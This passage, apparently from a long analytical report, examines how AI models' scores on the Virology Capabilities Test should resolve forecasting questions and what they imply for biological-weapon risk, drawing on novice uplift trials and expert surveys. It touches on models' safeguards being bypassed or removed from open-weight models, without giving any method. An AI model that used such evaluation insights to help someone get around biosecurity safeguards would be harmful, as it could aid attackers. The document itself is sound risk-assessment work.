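| GPT-5.6 Sol, pre-release | 53.5% | Above every expert | Best configuration, content filters off | SecureBio, quoted by OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5% | Not given | 350 questions | OpenAI |
| Beam | 52% | Not given | 107 text-only questions, 3 runs | Reflection |

The figures for Claude are hard to trace. TakeOverBench quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, so it may have taken them from Anthropic's documents. But it links the whole table to the April 2025 paper, which cannot contain results for models released between August and November of that year. A resolver should look for each figure in Anthropic's system card before using it.

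Grok's 61.0% warrants even more caution. LLM Stats marks it as self-reported and lists no verified results, and the score is well above any that SecureBio had measured by April 2026. xAI may have gotten better performance from the model, or it may have used only some of the questions or a more lenient scoring rule.

The name given to the test's format can be misleading. A page of notes titled *SecureBio* lists the VCT among Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview and calls it "multiple-choice", but the experts took the multiple-response version. If a company instead asked its model for one option per question, its score would not be comparable with the experts'.

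OpenAI may have changed its format in this way. Its 2025 model card for gpt-oss gave an average human score of 40% on the 350 virology questions. The GPT-5.6 card describes a set of the same size and cites an expert average of 22.1%. For that card, OpenAI used what it calls SecureBio's preferred settings and gave credit only for a perfect answer. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI used an easier format in 2025, so a resolver should not treat its older and newer scores as a single trend.

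OpenAI also reports a different score for GPT-5.6 Sol (55.5%) than SecureBio does (53.5%). A question about reaching 55% on "the VCT" would resolve YES on OpenAI's score and NO on SecureBio's. Unless the question specifies otherwise, SecureBio's score is the better choice because SecureBio's experts took its version of the test.

Codex, OpenAI's software for running a model as an agent, probably did not raise this model's score. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% without Codex, and the best configuration scored 53.5%.

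Refusals can affect scores much more. SecureBio saw none from GPT-5.5 on the VCT, but on its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Both models beat GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's "refusal-corrected" scores, which cover only the questions a model answered, but those questions may be easier than the rest. If a forecasting question has no rule on refusals, the resolver should use the score on the whole test.

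The most useful source for a resolver is probably SecureBio's public dashboard, which has all of its model scores. It covers models from nine companies, and SecureBio tests them with identical configurations, so differences between models are less likely to come from the set-up. SecureBio adds results over time, so the resolver should save a dated copy.

### When accuracy gives a percentile

Most of the later scores are accuracy figures. A resolver can work out a percentile from one by counting the experts who scored below the model, if everyone answered the same questions in the same format and the evaluators published each expert's score. With the VCT's matched subsets, the resolver also needs the model's result on every question and a list of which questions each expert answered. SecureBio has this information, but a single accuracy figure does not include it.

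In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports that the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, rounds this to 31%, and treats it as a conservative estimate of the 80th-percentile score. Every model in the card scores above 31%.

The shortcut is reasonable as a warning sign, but it can give the wrong resolution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% in April 2025, above 31%, but it outscored only 27 experts on their own questions, and an 80% threshold requires 29. A published score can also understate how a model compares with experts. TakeOverBench lists GPT-4o at 19%, below the experts' average of 22.1%, although according to Cai it matched the median expert.

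Interpolating between known results is also risky. In the April 2025 table, Gemini 2.5 Pro has 37.6% and 29 wins, and o3 has 43.8% and 34 wins. A straight line between them gives Claude Opus 4.1, at 43%, about 33 wins, which is the minimum for a 90% threshold, so one expert's result would decide the question. Resolving it therefore requires the actual count, although the estimate can still be used for forecasting.

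Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 48%, so it probably beat at least as many experts as o3. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to beat all 36 experts in SecureBio's tests, so Claude Opus 4.5 beat at most 35. If a question asks whether any model released by the end of 2025 outscores 95% of the panel, the answer may depend on whether Claude Opus 4.5 beat 34 experts or 35. The resolver should ask SecureBio for the count, if it has one.

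### Beyond the last expert

Once a model has beaten all 36 experts, the best percentile cannot rise further. GPT-5.6 Sol is more accurate than GPT-5.5, but both have the highest possible percentile, and a newer model such as GPT-6 Astra could not get a higher one.

Accuracy can still rise. In 2025 Ho and Berg identified the VCT as the only one of three biological-risk tests that models had not largely saturated, and GPT-5.6 Sol gets almost half the questions wrong. A forecasting question could ask when a model will reach 70%, but a YES would no longer show how the model compares with people.

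Errors in the answer key may keep even a perfect test-taker well below 100%, and some of the disagreements SecureBio noticed between models and the key may be such errors. Under the all-or-nothing rule, one wrong statement in the key is enough to mark a correct response to the whole question as wrong. Suppose each question has seven statements and the key is wrong about one statement in 20, at random. Someone who judged every statement correctly would score $0.95^7$, or about 70%. If the key were wrong about one in ten, that person would score about 48%.

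GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, so an error rate of one in ten in the answer key looks too high. It is still possible, because a model that has learned the consensus may get credit for repeating its mistakes. Nobody has published an error rate for the key, so the highest score a fully correct test-taker could reach is unknown.

Recent results are consistent with a low ceiling on VCT scores. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio measured a rise of about nine percentage points on World-Class Biology but only one or two on the VCT. This doesn't establish a ceiling, because the slower progress could also be due to the VCT's images, which World-Class Biology doesn't have.

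### Disputed answers

If someone challenges the answer key before a forecast question resolves, the resolver should first check whether the dispute could change the outcome. Correcting the answer to a test question affects only the comparisons with experts who answered it, and it changes the number of experts the model outscored only if the model and an expert were tied or nearly tied.

The direction of a correction also matters. If SecureBio changes an entry to the model's answer, the model gains a point. An expert who gave the same answer also gains one, and an expert whose answer matched the old key loses one, so the model's lead over each expert stays the same or grows. If SecureBio sided with the models in the cases it noticed, the corrections could therefore turn a NO into a YES but not the reverse. A correction could overturn a YES only if it went against a model answer that matched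 the old key, or if it favoured an expert whose answer differed from both the model's and the old key.

If SecureBio has corrected the answer key, the resolver should use the corrected key only if SecureBio has also rescored the experts with it. Otherwise, the percentile would compare scores marked with different keys, and the original key is fairer because it was used for both the model and the experts. SecureBio publishes errata for its reports, so a resolver can check for corrections, and the platform should set a date after which new corrections no longer count.

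### Leaked questions

A model that saw the questions in training might remember the answers, and developers have access to at least part of the test. The Claude Opus 4.5 card, which TakeOverBench quotes, describes the VCT as shared among the major companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. SecureBio's principles for model assessment forbid companies from training on its tests. SecureBio also adds canary strings, distinctive text that helps it find public copies, checks whether tasks have leaked, and withholds the answers to the tests it runs privately. It keeps some questions from everyone outside the organisation and compares each model's scores on the hidden and shared questions.

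That comparison can detect a large leak but may miss a moderate one. Suppose a model scores 60% on 300 shared questions and 50% on 50 hidden ones. The margin of error on the difference is about 15 percentage points, so the 10-point gap could be due to chance.

Scores on related tests provide another check for leaked questions. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also outscored the experts on SecureBio's three non-public tests, except that GPT-5.5 did not beat one expert on World-Class Biology. Leaked VCT questions would not explain those results, so suspicion of a leak is by itself a poor reason to withhold a YES for these two models. A resolver should ask for stronger evidence when a model does far better on the VCT than on related tests, or when only its developer has reported the score.

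### Old versions of the test

A reader commenting on SecureBio's April 2025 post asked whether there were plans to update the VCT leaderboard, and the question has no visible reply. A resolver who relied on an out-of-date leaderboard might wrongly conclude that no model had improved on o3, so the resolver should look for newer reports before choosing NO.

Replacing the test matters more than not updating a web page. The July 2026 release, which Reflection used for the *Beam Model Technical Report*, has 172 questions with images, 49 fewer than the original. It may have dropped many of the questions that some experts answered, which would make those experts' scores less reliable.

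If a question names only "the VCT", the newest release is a sensible choice, as long as SecureBio has recalculated the experts' scores on the questions that remain. If it names the April 2025 version, only a run on those 322 questions should count. If SecureBio stops supplying that version before anyone has tested the model, annulling the question is fairest. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers similar topics, but its questions and expert scores are different, so substituting it would change what was forecast.

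## Whether a high score means real help in the laboratory

At least three models have outscored every expert on SecureBio's April 2025 panel, so a question about that panel would resolve YES at any threshold. Some readers will take that YES to mean that AI can help an untrained attacker make a biological weapon. To get from the score to that conclusion, they have to accept five premises:

1. The model gives sound advice about real laboratory problems.
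2. A person without expert training can ask the right question and recognise a good answer.
3. Good advice leads to success at the bench.
4. Troubleshooting is what holds attackers back.
5. The models that attackers can get will give them the advice.

The VCT provides direct evidence only about a model's advice, so researchers have had to run separate studies on whether that advice helps people in the laboratory. According to a post by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, the largest of these studies was run because, despite o3's result, it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

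### How sound the advice is

A YES resolution is good evidence that a model's advice compares well with an individual expert's, but matching the answer key does not prove that the advice would work in a laboratory.

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) comes closer to a practical test. The company reports that GPT-5 suggested changes that made a molecular cloning protocol 79 times as efficient. This is a developer's claim about its own model, and improving a procedure is a different task from working out why one failed. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus.

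*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports the full results of Active Site's trial with 153 novices, found much weaker advice on the same kind of work. Models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for molecular cloning. The two findings are compatible, because the novices had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks and may have asked worse questions than OpenAI's researchers did.

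Even a model that beats every expert makes many mistakes. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the VCT, so in almost half of its answers at least one judgement differed from the answer key. Some of those mistakes would be harmless in practice, but others could waste weeks of someone's work. A YES resolution therefore supports the claim that the model's advice is as good as an expert's, but not that a user can rely on it.

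### Asking the question and recognising the answer

A novice may not be able to describe a failed experiment as well as the VCT's questions do. Even if they can, they still have to decide whether to believe the model's answer.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (February 2026) is the best evidence on that second problem. Ten novices took the written tests, alternating between tasks with AI models and with the internet alone. On the VCT they scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while the experts averaged 22.2%.

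The study used 60 VCT questions and gave each to two participants. If half the answers came from each condition, the novices got about 17 of 60 right with models and 3 without. That gap is too large to explain by luck on individual questions. But ten people are a small sample, and some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so other novices might do worse.

The comparison with experts is less certain. The assisted novices' score of 27.7% is based on 60 answers, so its margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, and the experts' 22.2% is well within that range. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the experts scored higher than the assisted novices, 32.5% to 25.3%.

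The study's headline figure is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but its confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer, not the share of right answers. Accuracy across all the tasks was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, a ratio of roughly 3.4.

Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, almost twice the assisted novices' score. On the VCT, o3, one of the models the novices could use, had scored 43.8% in SecureBio's own run. Someone who copied o3's answer to every question might have outscored the assisted novices by about 16 points.

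The novices evidently rejected some correct answers. About 83% of participants with models tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Participants were also overconfident. When those using models said they were 100% confident, they scored only about 45% on average.

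These results support Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that untrained users cannot tell whether advice is correct. But in a laboratory, unlike in an exam, someone who follows bad advice will often see the experiment fail and can try again. Recognising a good answer also matters less as models improve, because a user who trusts a model that is nearly always right will rarely follow bad advice.

Users still have to know what to ask, however good the model is. The study provides little evidence on whether they do, because its participants received questions that experts had already written. In one of its longer virology tasks, participants without models scored 58.2%, against 53.4% for those with them. The organisers had given participants the key scientific paper for that task, and they think this removed the need to search the literature, which is where a model might have helped most. This result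 deserves less weight than the others because the organisers also left out part of the instructions by mistake.

### From advice to success at the bench

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices do physical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models but no laboratory instruction beyond safety. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

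About 81% of the participants were undergraduates, and half were studying biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The tasks used harmless materials to represent parts of the work of making a virus. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with access to models completed all three, as did five people without access. The paper gives most of the other results as differences and ratios, so the percentages below are calculated from those.

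| Task | With models | Internet alone | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (preliminary) | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

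The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. Cell culture came closest to a clear difference, with a P value of 0.059 (values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

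Hong and colleagues did not adjust those results for testing several tasks, which raises the chance that a result on one of them looks significant by luck. Leaving out people who missed sessions can also make the two groups less comparable than they were at the start.

Hong and colleagues also recorded how far people got by dividing the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries forward. A separate analysis of the furthest step each person reached gave a probability of 81% to 96% that AI helped, depending on the task.

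Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that AI access makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices would succeed at a task with the internet alone, about 14% would succeed if they also had AI access, with a plausible range of 7% to 26%. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

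### How much the bench trial rules out

The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. The organisers had assumed that 40.4% of people with models and 18.8% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, and even the more cautious forecasters in a companion survey expected 27% and 12%. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. With five successes in the internet group, the group with models would have needed 13, about 2.6 times the rate, for the difference to be statistically significant.

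The trial's models are also out of date. The best ones available when it began were from o3's generation, and later models score considerably higher on the VCT. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

Participants may have underused the models. Some hardly used them, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. But people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. Extra use may not have helped, or the people who were stuck may have asked the most questions.

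In other ways the trial was easier than an attacker's task. Participants had a working laboratory and an inventory that included the right materials. They did the tasks separately rather than as one complete project, and the organisers had simplified the cloning. The 5.2% is therefore not an estimate of how many novices could make a dangerous virus.

This evidence is compatible with a modest benefit from mid-2025 models, and perhaps a doubling of success on some tasks. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that those models turned ordinary novices into competent virologists, even though o3 had outscored 94% of the expert panel before the trial began.

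Other bench studies add little evidence. Hong and colleagues describe earlier ones as rare and usually limited to ten participants or fewer. In one of them, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) compared an AI reasoning model with the internet alone, using ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no laboratory experience. The results favoured the model but were not statistically significant. If the groups had five people each, three successes against none would not have been significant, but four against none would.

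No randomised bench trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, although newer studies have tested written work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that tested a pre-release model against internet access, with participants who were not experts in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear subjects. The organisers invited more than 7,000 people and obtained 527 usable teams. Samples of that size are much harder to achieve when every participant needs weeks in a laboratory.

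The *Beam Model Technical Report* includes a much smaller trial, in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a virus. Some used an early version of Beam and others used Kimi K3, an existing model. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. No group had the internet alone, so the trial could compare the two models but could not measure how much either improved on a search engine. Reflection says it is in the early stages of bench trials for more capable models.

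### The argument over unwritten skill

Sceptics such as Ouagrham-Gormley disagree with Ho and Berg about how much a lack of hands-on skill holds people back, and the novice trial contains evidence for both sides.

Some findings support the sceptics. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how someone holds a tool or what healthy cells look like, which is difficult to explain in text. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. This suggests that models seem more helpful to people who have not tried them.

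But more than half of the novices with only the internet succeeded at cell culture. Scientists traditionally learn cell culture from a mentor, since it involves careful handling and judging cells by eye. Hong and colleagues conclude that it may depend less on personal teaching than people had assumed. At least for routine work, motivated students can apparently learn some hands-on skills from videos and practice.

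Molecular cloning caused much more trouble, and the models' mistakes there involved knowledge that people can write down. Participants needed the right DNA sequences and reagents. Those with models submitted their first requests sooner but asked for the correct materials about as often as the others. Better models could remove this obstacle without teaching anyone a physical skill. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, AI agents already outperform the median expert at designing DNA fragments on a computer.

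The user also seems to matter. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, people with scientific or technical backgrounds scored 77.8% on a DNA-fragment task with models and 16.7% without them. They had models of roughly the same generation as the novices in the bench trial, but they had programming experience and did all the work on a computer.

The need for unwritten skill is probably a weaker barrier to routine tasks than the strongest sceptics suggest, but it may still be a serious barrier to harder work. Participants in both studies worked alone, so neither study tested the knowledge that only an experienced team holds.

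### Whether troubleshooting is what holds attackers back

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* objects that knowledge is not enough for an attack, which also requires materials, equipment, training and a successful release of the agent. The review cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. It recommends studying the whole process instead of concentrating on models' biological knowledge.

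In the bench trial, novices who eventually succeeded at molecular cloning, virus production or RNA quantification made a median of only two attempts. Hong and colleagues note that researching an approach and identifying the right materials kept some participants from beginning meaningful work. Reaching a serious first attempt may therefore have been harder for these novices than repairing a failed one. This evidence is only suggestive, because the people who never succeeded could still have needed troubleshooting most.

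Troubleshooting does not have to be the only obstacle for better advice to matter. Suppose a share $f$ of the people who have everything else they need fail because they cannot solve laboratory problems. Perfect troubleshooting advice could then multiply the number who succeed by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

If half of them fail for this reason, perfect advice would double the number of successes. If 90% do, it would multiply the number by ten, but if 10% do, it would increase the number by about 11%. Nobody knows $f$ for biological attacks, and a higher VCT score does not help estimate it.

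### Whether attackers can get the advice

The models in the novice bench trial had no safety classifiers, so an ordinary user may get much less help than the participants did. Claude Opus 4, for example, refused most of the questions on SecureBio's test about dangerous pathogens.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* is less reassuring. It reports that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. This figure comes from software that searched participants' written comments for complaints, so it does not measure the share of requests the models answered. Someone who met a refusal and did not mention it would count as having no difficulty. The same analysis recorded language-model refusals for 22% of participants in the condition without models, which suggests that the software made many mistakes.

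Laboratory techniques have many legitimate uses, so a company that blocked every question about them would also block ordinary researchers. Someone with a harmful purpose could ask for help with a standard method without revealing that purpose, and the model would have little reason to refuse.

Models that anyone can download pose a different problem, because users can modify them and remove their safeguards. These models can be relevant even if they are less capable than the best commercial ones. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes an open model that roughly matches the human baseline on the VCT. For a forecast about attackers, the best model without enforceable safeguards may therefore provide the most useful score, whatever the question's resolution rule.

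### Trained biologists have fewer gaps to fill

A trained biologist can describe a failed experiment accurately, reject implausible suggestions and carry out the good ones. Hong and colleagues think this may explain why their results look weaker than reports of AI helping experienced researchers. A trained user may gain more than a novice from the same advice, even though the novice has more to learn.

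AI developers have tested trained users on written plans. In 2024 OpenAI studied 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, some using GPT-4 and the internet and others using only the internet. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for biologists and 0.25 for students, and the average completeness score by 0.82 and 0.41. These increases were not statistically significant, but the biologists gained at least twice as much as the students on both measures.

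Anthropic has reported larger effects with newer models. In its trial of Claude Opus 4.5, PhD-level participants planning the reconstruction of a virus scored 1.97 times as high with the model as with the internet alone. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial involving 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. The difference was significant, but even the best plans were not fully viable.

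These studies used different tasks and scoring scales, so their numbers do not form a trend. The numbers also depend heavily on the graders, because nobody carried out the plans. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* lists the consultancy Gryphon Scientific as the outside party in three early studies: OpenAI's, RAND's and Anthropic's test of Claude 3. Outside involvement is useful, but using the same consultancy makes the studies less independent of each other. Anthropic's later results also come from its tests of its own models, though a company would seem to have little commercial reason to exaggerate this kind of danger.

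The panel's low scores on the VCT suggest that even trained biologists have plenty to gain from a model's help. A legitimate researcher can fill gaps in knowledge by asking colleagues, but an attacker might avoid doing so for fear of arousing suspicion, and could ask a model instead.

The value of a YES therefore depends on who would be using the model:

| User | What the user already has | How much a YES adds to the case for concern |
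|---|---|---|
| Novice | Access to the internet | Little, because a novice may lack several other things |
| Biologist from another field | Bench skills and the ability to describe a problem | Most, because specialised advice may be the main thing missing |
| Virologist working within a specialty | Bench skills and much of the specialised knowledge | Some, because the model can replace colleagues |
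| Well-staffed weapons programme | Specialists who can consult one another | Little, unless the model also beats teams |

For a biologist from another field, a YES resolution supports the claim that the model's advice is sound, and the biologist's training makes it more plausible that they will ask good questions and do competent bench work. A YES doesn't show whether troubleshooting is their main obstacle or whether an available model will answer their questions. No published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps such biologists at the bench, so the most relevant experiment would repeat Active Site's design with trained biologists and current models.

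## How far a YES should move a forecast of epidemic risk

Until someone runs that experiment, turning a high score into a risk estimate requires judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments) how evidence about AI would change their estimate of epidemic risk. In its VCT survey, respondents imagined a model with a very high score, and their estimate rose fivefold. A model had achieved that score by the time of the next survey, which was about the novice bench trial, but the estimate was no higher than the first survey's starting estimate.

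### The fivefold estimate

The VCT survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. It covered 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute asked them for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and the median expert said 0.3%.

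Respondents then gave conditional forecasts for 13 scenarios, each assuming that AI had reached some new capability by early 2026. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. Several other capabilities raised the median forecast by similar amounts, and the superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts'. A yearly risk of 0.3% adds up to about 3% over ten years, and a yearly risk of 1.5% to about 14%.

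The median respondent did not expect a model to match the best team until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then found that o3 could already do it.

The institute does not explain in its summary or its memo how it formed the five teams or how team members agreed on an answer, both of which affect how demanding the standard is. Colleagues from one laboratory tend to share habits and blind spots, so they would gain less from working together than specialists with different experience. The best of five scores also partly reflects luck, which makes it harder to match than a typical team's score.

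TIME reported the findings under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The headline treats the test result as a cause of the extra risk, but a conditional forecast does not have to mean that. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what a fivefold increase implies:

$$\frac{P(\text{epidemic}\mid\text{score})}{P(\text{epidemic})}=\frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{epidemic})}{P(\text{score})}$$

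Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a model matches the best team by early 2026. If a YES would raise their forecast of epidemic risk fivefold, then they expect a model to match the team by that date in half of the possible futures that contain an epidemic. AI might have helped to cause those epidemics, but a match might also just be more common in futures where all kinds of technology advance quickly.

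The formula also limits who can consistently hold both estimates. No probability can exceed 100%, so a fivefold increase is possible only if the forecaster gave the score at most a 20% chance. Most respondents probably did, since they expected it after 2030. Someone who already thought the score likely would have needed a higher starting estimate of epidemic risk or a smaller increase, so the fivefold figure applies only to forecasters who thought the score unlikely.

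### What forecasters expected from the bench trial

In August 2025 Active Site told the institute about its trial with novices, and Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were in. The respondents were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. They predicted what share of novices would complete all three core tasks:

| Median forecast | Internet alone | With models |
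|---|---|---|
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists, who had the most relevant laboratory experience, made the forecasts furthest from the result, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The groups were too small to establish this ranking firmly.

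Respondents also estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial's results may not explain the whole change, because respondents had also seen one another's forecasts.

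Parry and colleagues then asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. The median risk estimate was 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, and 1.3% if half succeeded, compared with 0.3% for a trial in which only 5% succeeded. A tenfold increase in laboratory success raised the estimated risk a little over fourfold, which makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles.

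Respondents did not expect such results soon. After learning what had happened in 2025, they predicted that 7% of novices with models would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

### Why the estimate did not rise to 1.5%

The institute had already published o3's result when respondents in the trial survey gave their initial estimate of 0.3%. If they had shared the views of the VCT survey's experts, they should have answered about 1.5%.

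A different mix of respondents should not explain much of the gap, because superforecasters and specialists gave similar answers in the VCT survey. The two groups often see these risks differently, however. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on an earlier tournament with 170 participants, about half from each group, and notes substantial disagreement between them about biological catastrophes.

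Chance alone probably does not explain the gap either. Interpolating between the published quartiles gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.5% for the trial survey's median, and three-quarters of its respondents gave 1% or less. The VCT survey's 1.5% has its own margin of error, so the true gap could be smaller than it looks.

The two surveys also defined the event differently, which makes the gap harder to explain. The trial survey used a broader definition, which can only raise the probability. It counted outbreaks that killed at least 100,000 people or caused $1 trillion in damage, and it explicitly included accidents.

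Safeguards are a more plausible explanation for the gap. In another VCT survey scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricks for getting around safeguards) and the law required companies that make DNA to order to screen customers and orders. By August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had both added protections to their strongest models. But TIME reported that the law did not require DNA companies to screen orders, and users can remove the safeguards from models they download. Since only some of these measures were in place, they probably explain only part of the gap.

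The 1.25% estimate also suggests that respondents read the VCT condition as a sign of wider progress. Their median risk was slightly higher for a model that matches a team on this written test than for one that lets half of non-experts make a virus, even though the second model should be much more worrying. Respondents may have reasoned that if AI could do something so impressive by early 2026, it could also do many other dangerous things. When o3 passed, they could see which of those other abilities had come with it, and the trial later suggested that helping novices with hands-on work was not one of them.

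Forecasters may also have come to take the test less seriously once models passed it. The trial survey gives this some support. Before seeing the results, respondents expected models to more than double novices' success, yet their median risk estimate was only 0.3%. If they did not think substantial help with lab work would add much risk, they had little reason to worry about models passing a written test.

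Respondents to the institute's VCT survey expected models to match the virologists years later than they did, while respondents to its trial survey greatly overestimated how much models would help novices. Test scores and practical help were less closely linked than many people had assumed.

Wider progress and a lower opinion of the test probably explain most of the gap, with some contribution from safeguards. But the evidence is indirect, and other explanations are possible. Some respondents may not have heard about o3's result, and others may have started from the 0.3% the institute had already published. People also find it hard to distinguish between very small probabilities, so some respondents may have used 0.3% to mean little more than "unlikely".

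The clearest test would be to ask the same experts the original question again, which TIME reported the institute planned to do. If they now answered 1.5%, the difference between the surveys would have come mainly from who was surveyed. If they answered 0.3%, they would have changed their minds about what the score means.

### A YES that was coming anyway

How much a YES should change someone's mind depends on how likely it was if the worrying claim is false. Suppose the claim is that current models at least double novices' success in the laboratory. All the numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster starts with a 30% belief in the claim and thinks a YES is 95% likely if it is true. Bayes' rule gives the belief after a YES:

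$$P(\text{claim}\mid\text{YES})=\frac{0.30\times0.95}{0.30\times0.95+0.70\times q}$$

The remaining number, $q$, is the chance of a YES if the claim is false. It makes a large difference:

| Chance of a YES if the claim is false ($q$) | Belief after a YES | Belief after a NO |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 3% |
| 70% | 37% | 7% |
| 95% | 30% | 30% |

With $q$ at 20%, a YES more than doubles the forecaster's belief. With $q$ at 70%, models often pass the test without being much use to novices, so a YES adds only seven percentage points. A NO would be more informative, cutting the belief from 30% to 7%. With $q$ at 95%, a YES is equally likely whether or not models are much use to novices, so the belief stays at 30%.

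For tests like the VCT, $q$ was probably high well before the questions resolved. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* shows that the best score on the text-only questions more than quadrupled in under two and a half years. Anyone following that trend could have expected models to outscore most experts soon, whether or not the models helped beginners. By 2026 even a model with unremarkable results could beat the average expert. Every model tested in the *Beam Model Technical Report* beat the expert average on SecureBio's test about human pathogens.

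If the question set a harder comparison, such as requiring a model to outscore 38 of 40 experienced virologists recruited for the purpose, fewer people would be sure of the answer in advance. But a harder exam lowers $q$ only if the models that pass it are also more likely to help people in the laboratory.

A forecaster also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Someone who raised their estimate when SecureBio published o3's score should not raise it again when a platform resolves a question on that score. Later models that beat the same panel add little new evidence, since their success was almost certain once o3 had outscored 94% of the experts on it.

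It is harder to decide how to respond to an early YES. The VCT survey's respondents had expected to wait until after 2030, so o3's result was a surprise given their own forecasts and should have changed their estimates of risk a lot. They could reply that the result taught them that a model can pass the test without the other abilities they had imagined. In the example, they would be raising $q$ from 20% to 70% after seeing the result.

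That reply is reasonable if independent evidence supports it, and the bench trial provides some. Without such evidence, a forecaster could explain away every YES the same way. The best protection against this is to write down $q$ and the other probabilities before the question resolves, along with the kind of result that would justify changing them.

### What Righetti's model does with better laboratory advice

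A forecaster who believes that models help people in the laboratory still has to work out how much this adds to the risk of an epidemic. Righetti estimates that risk for one kind of attacker, an individual or a group of up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He divides potential attackers into three groups: people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or technology, and everyone else with enough money to try. For each group $g$, the model multiplies four quantities, and then multiplies the total by the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic:

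$$P(\text{epidemic in a year})\approx E\sum_{g}A_g\,L_g\,O_g\,R_g$$

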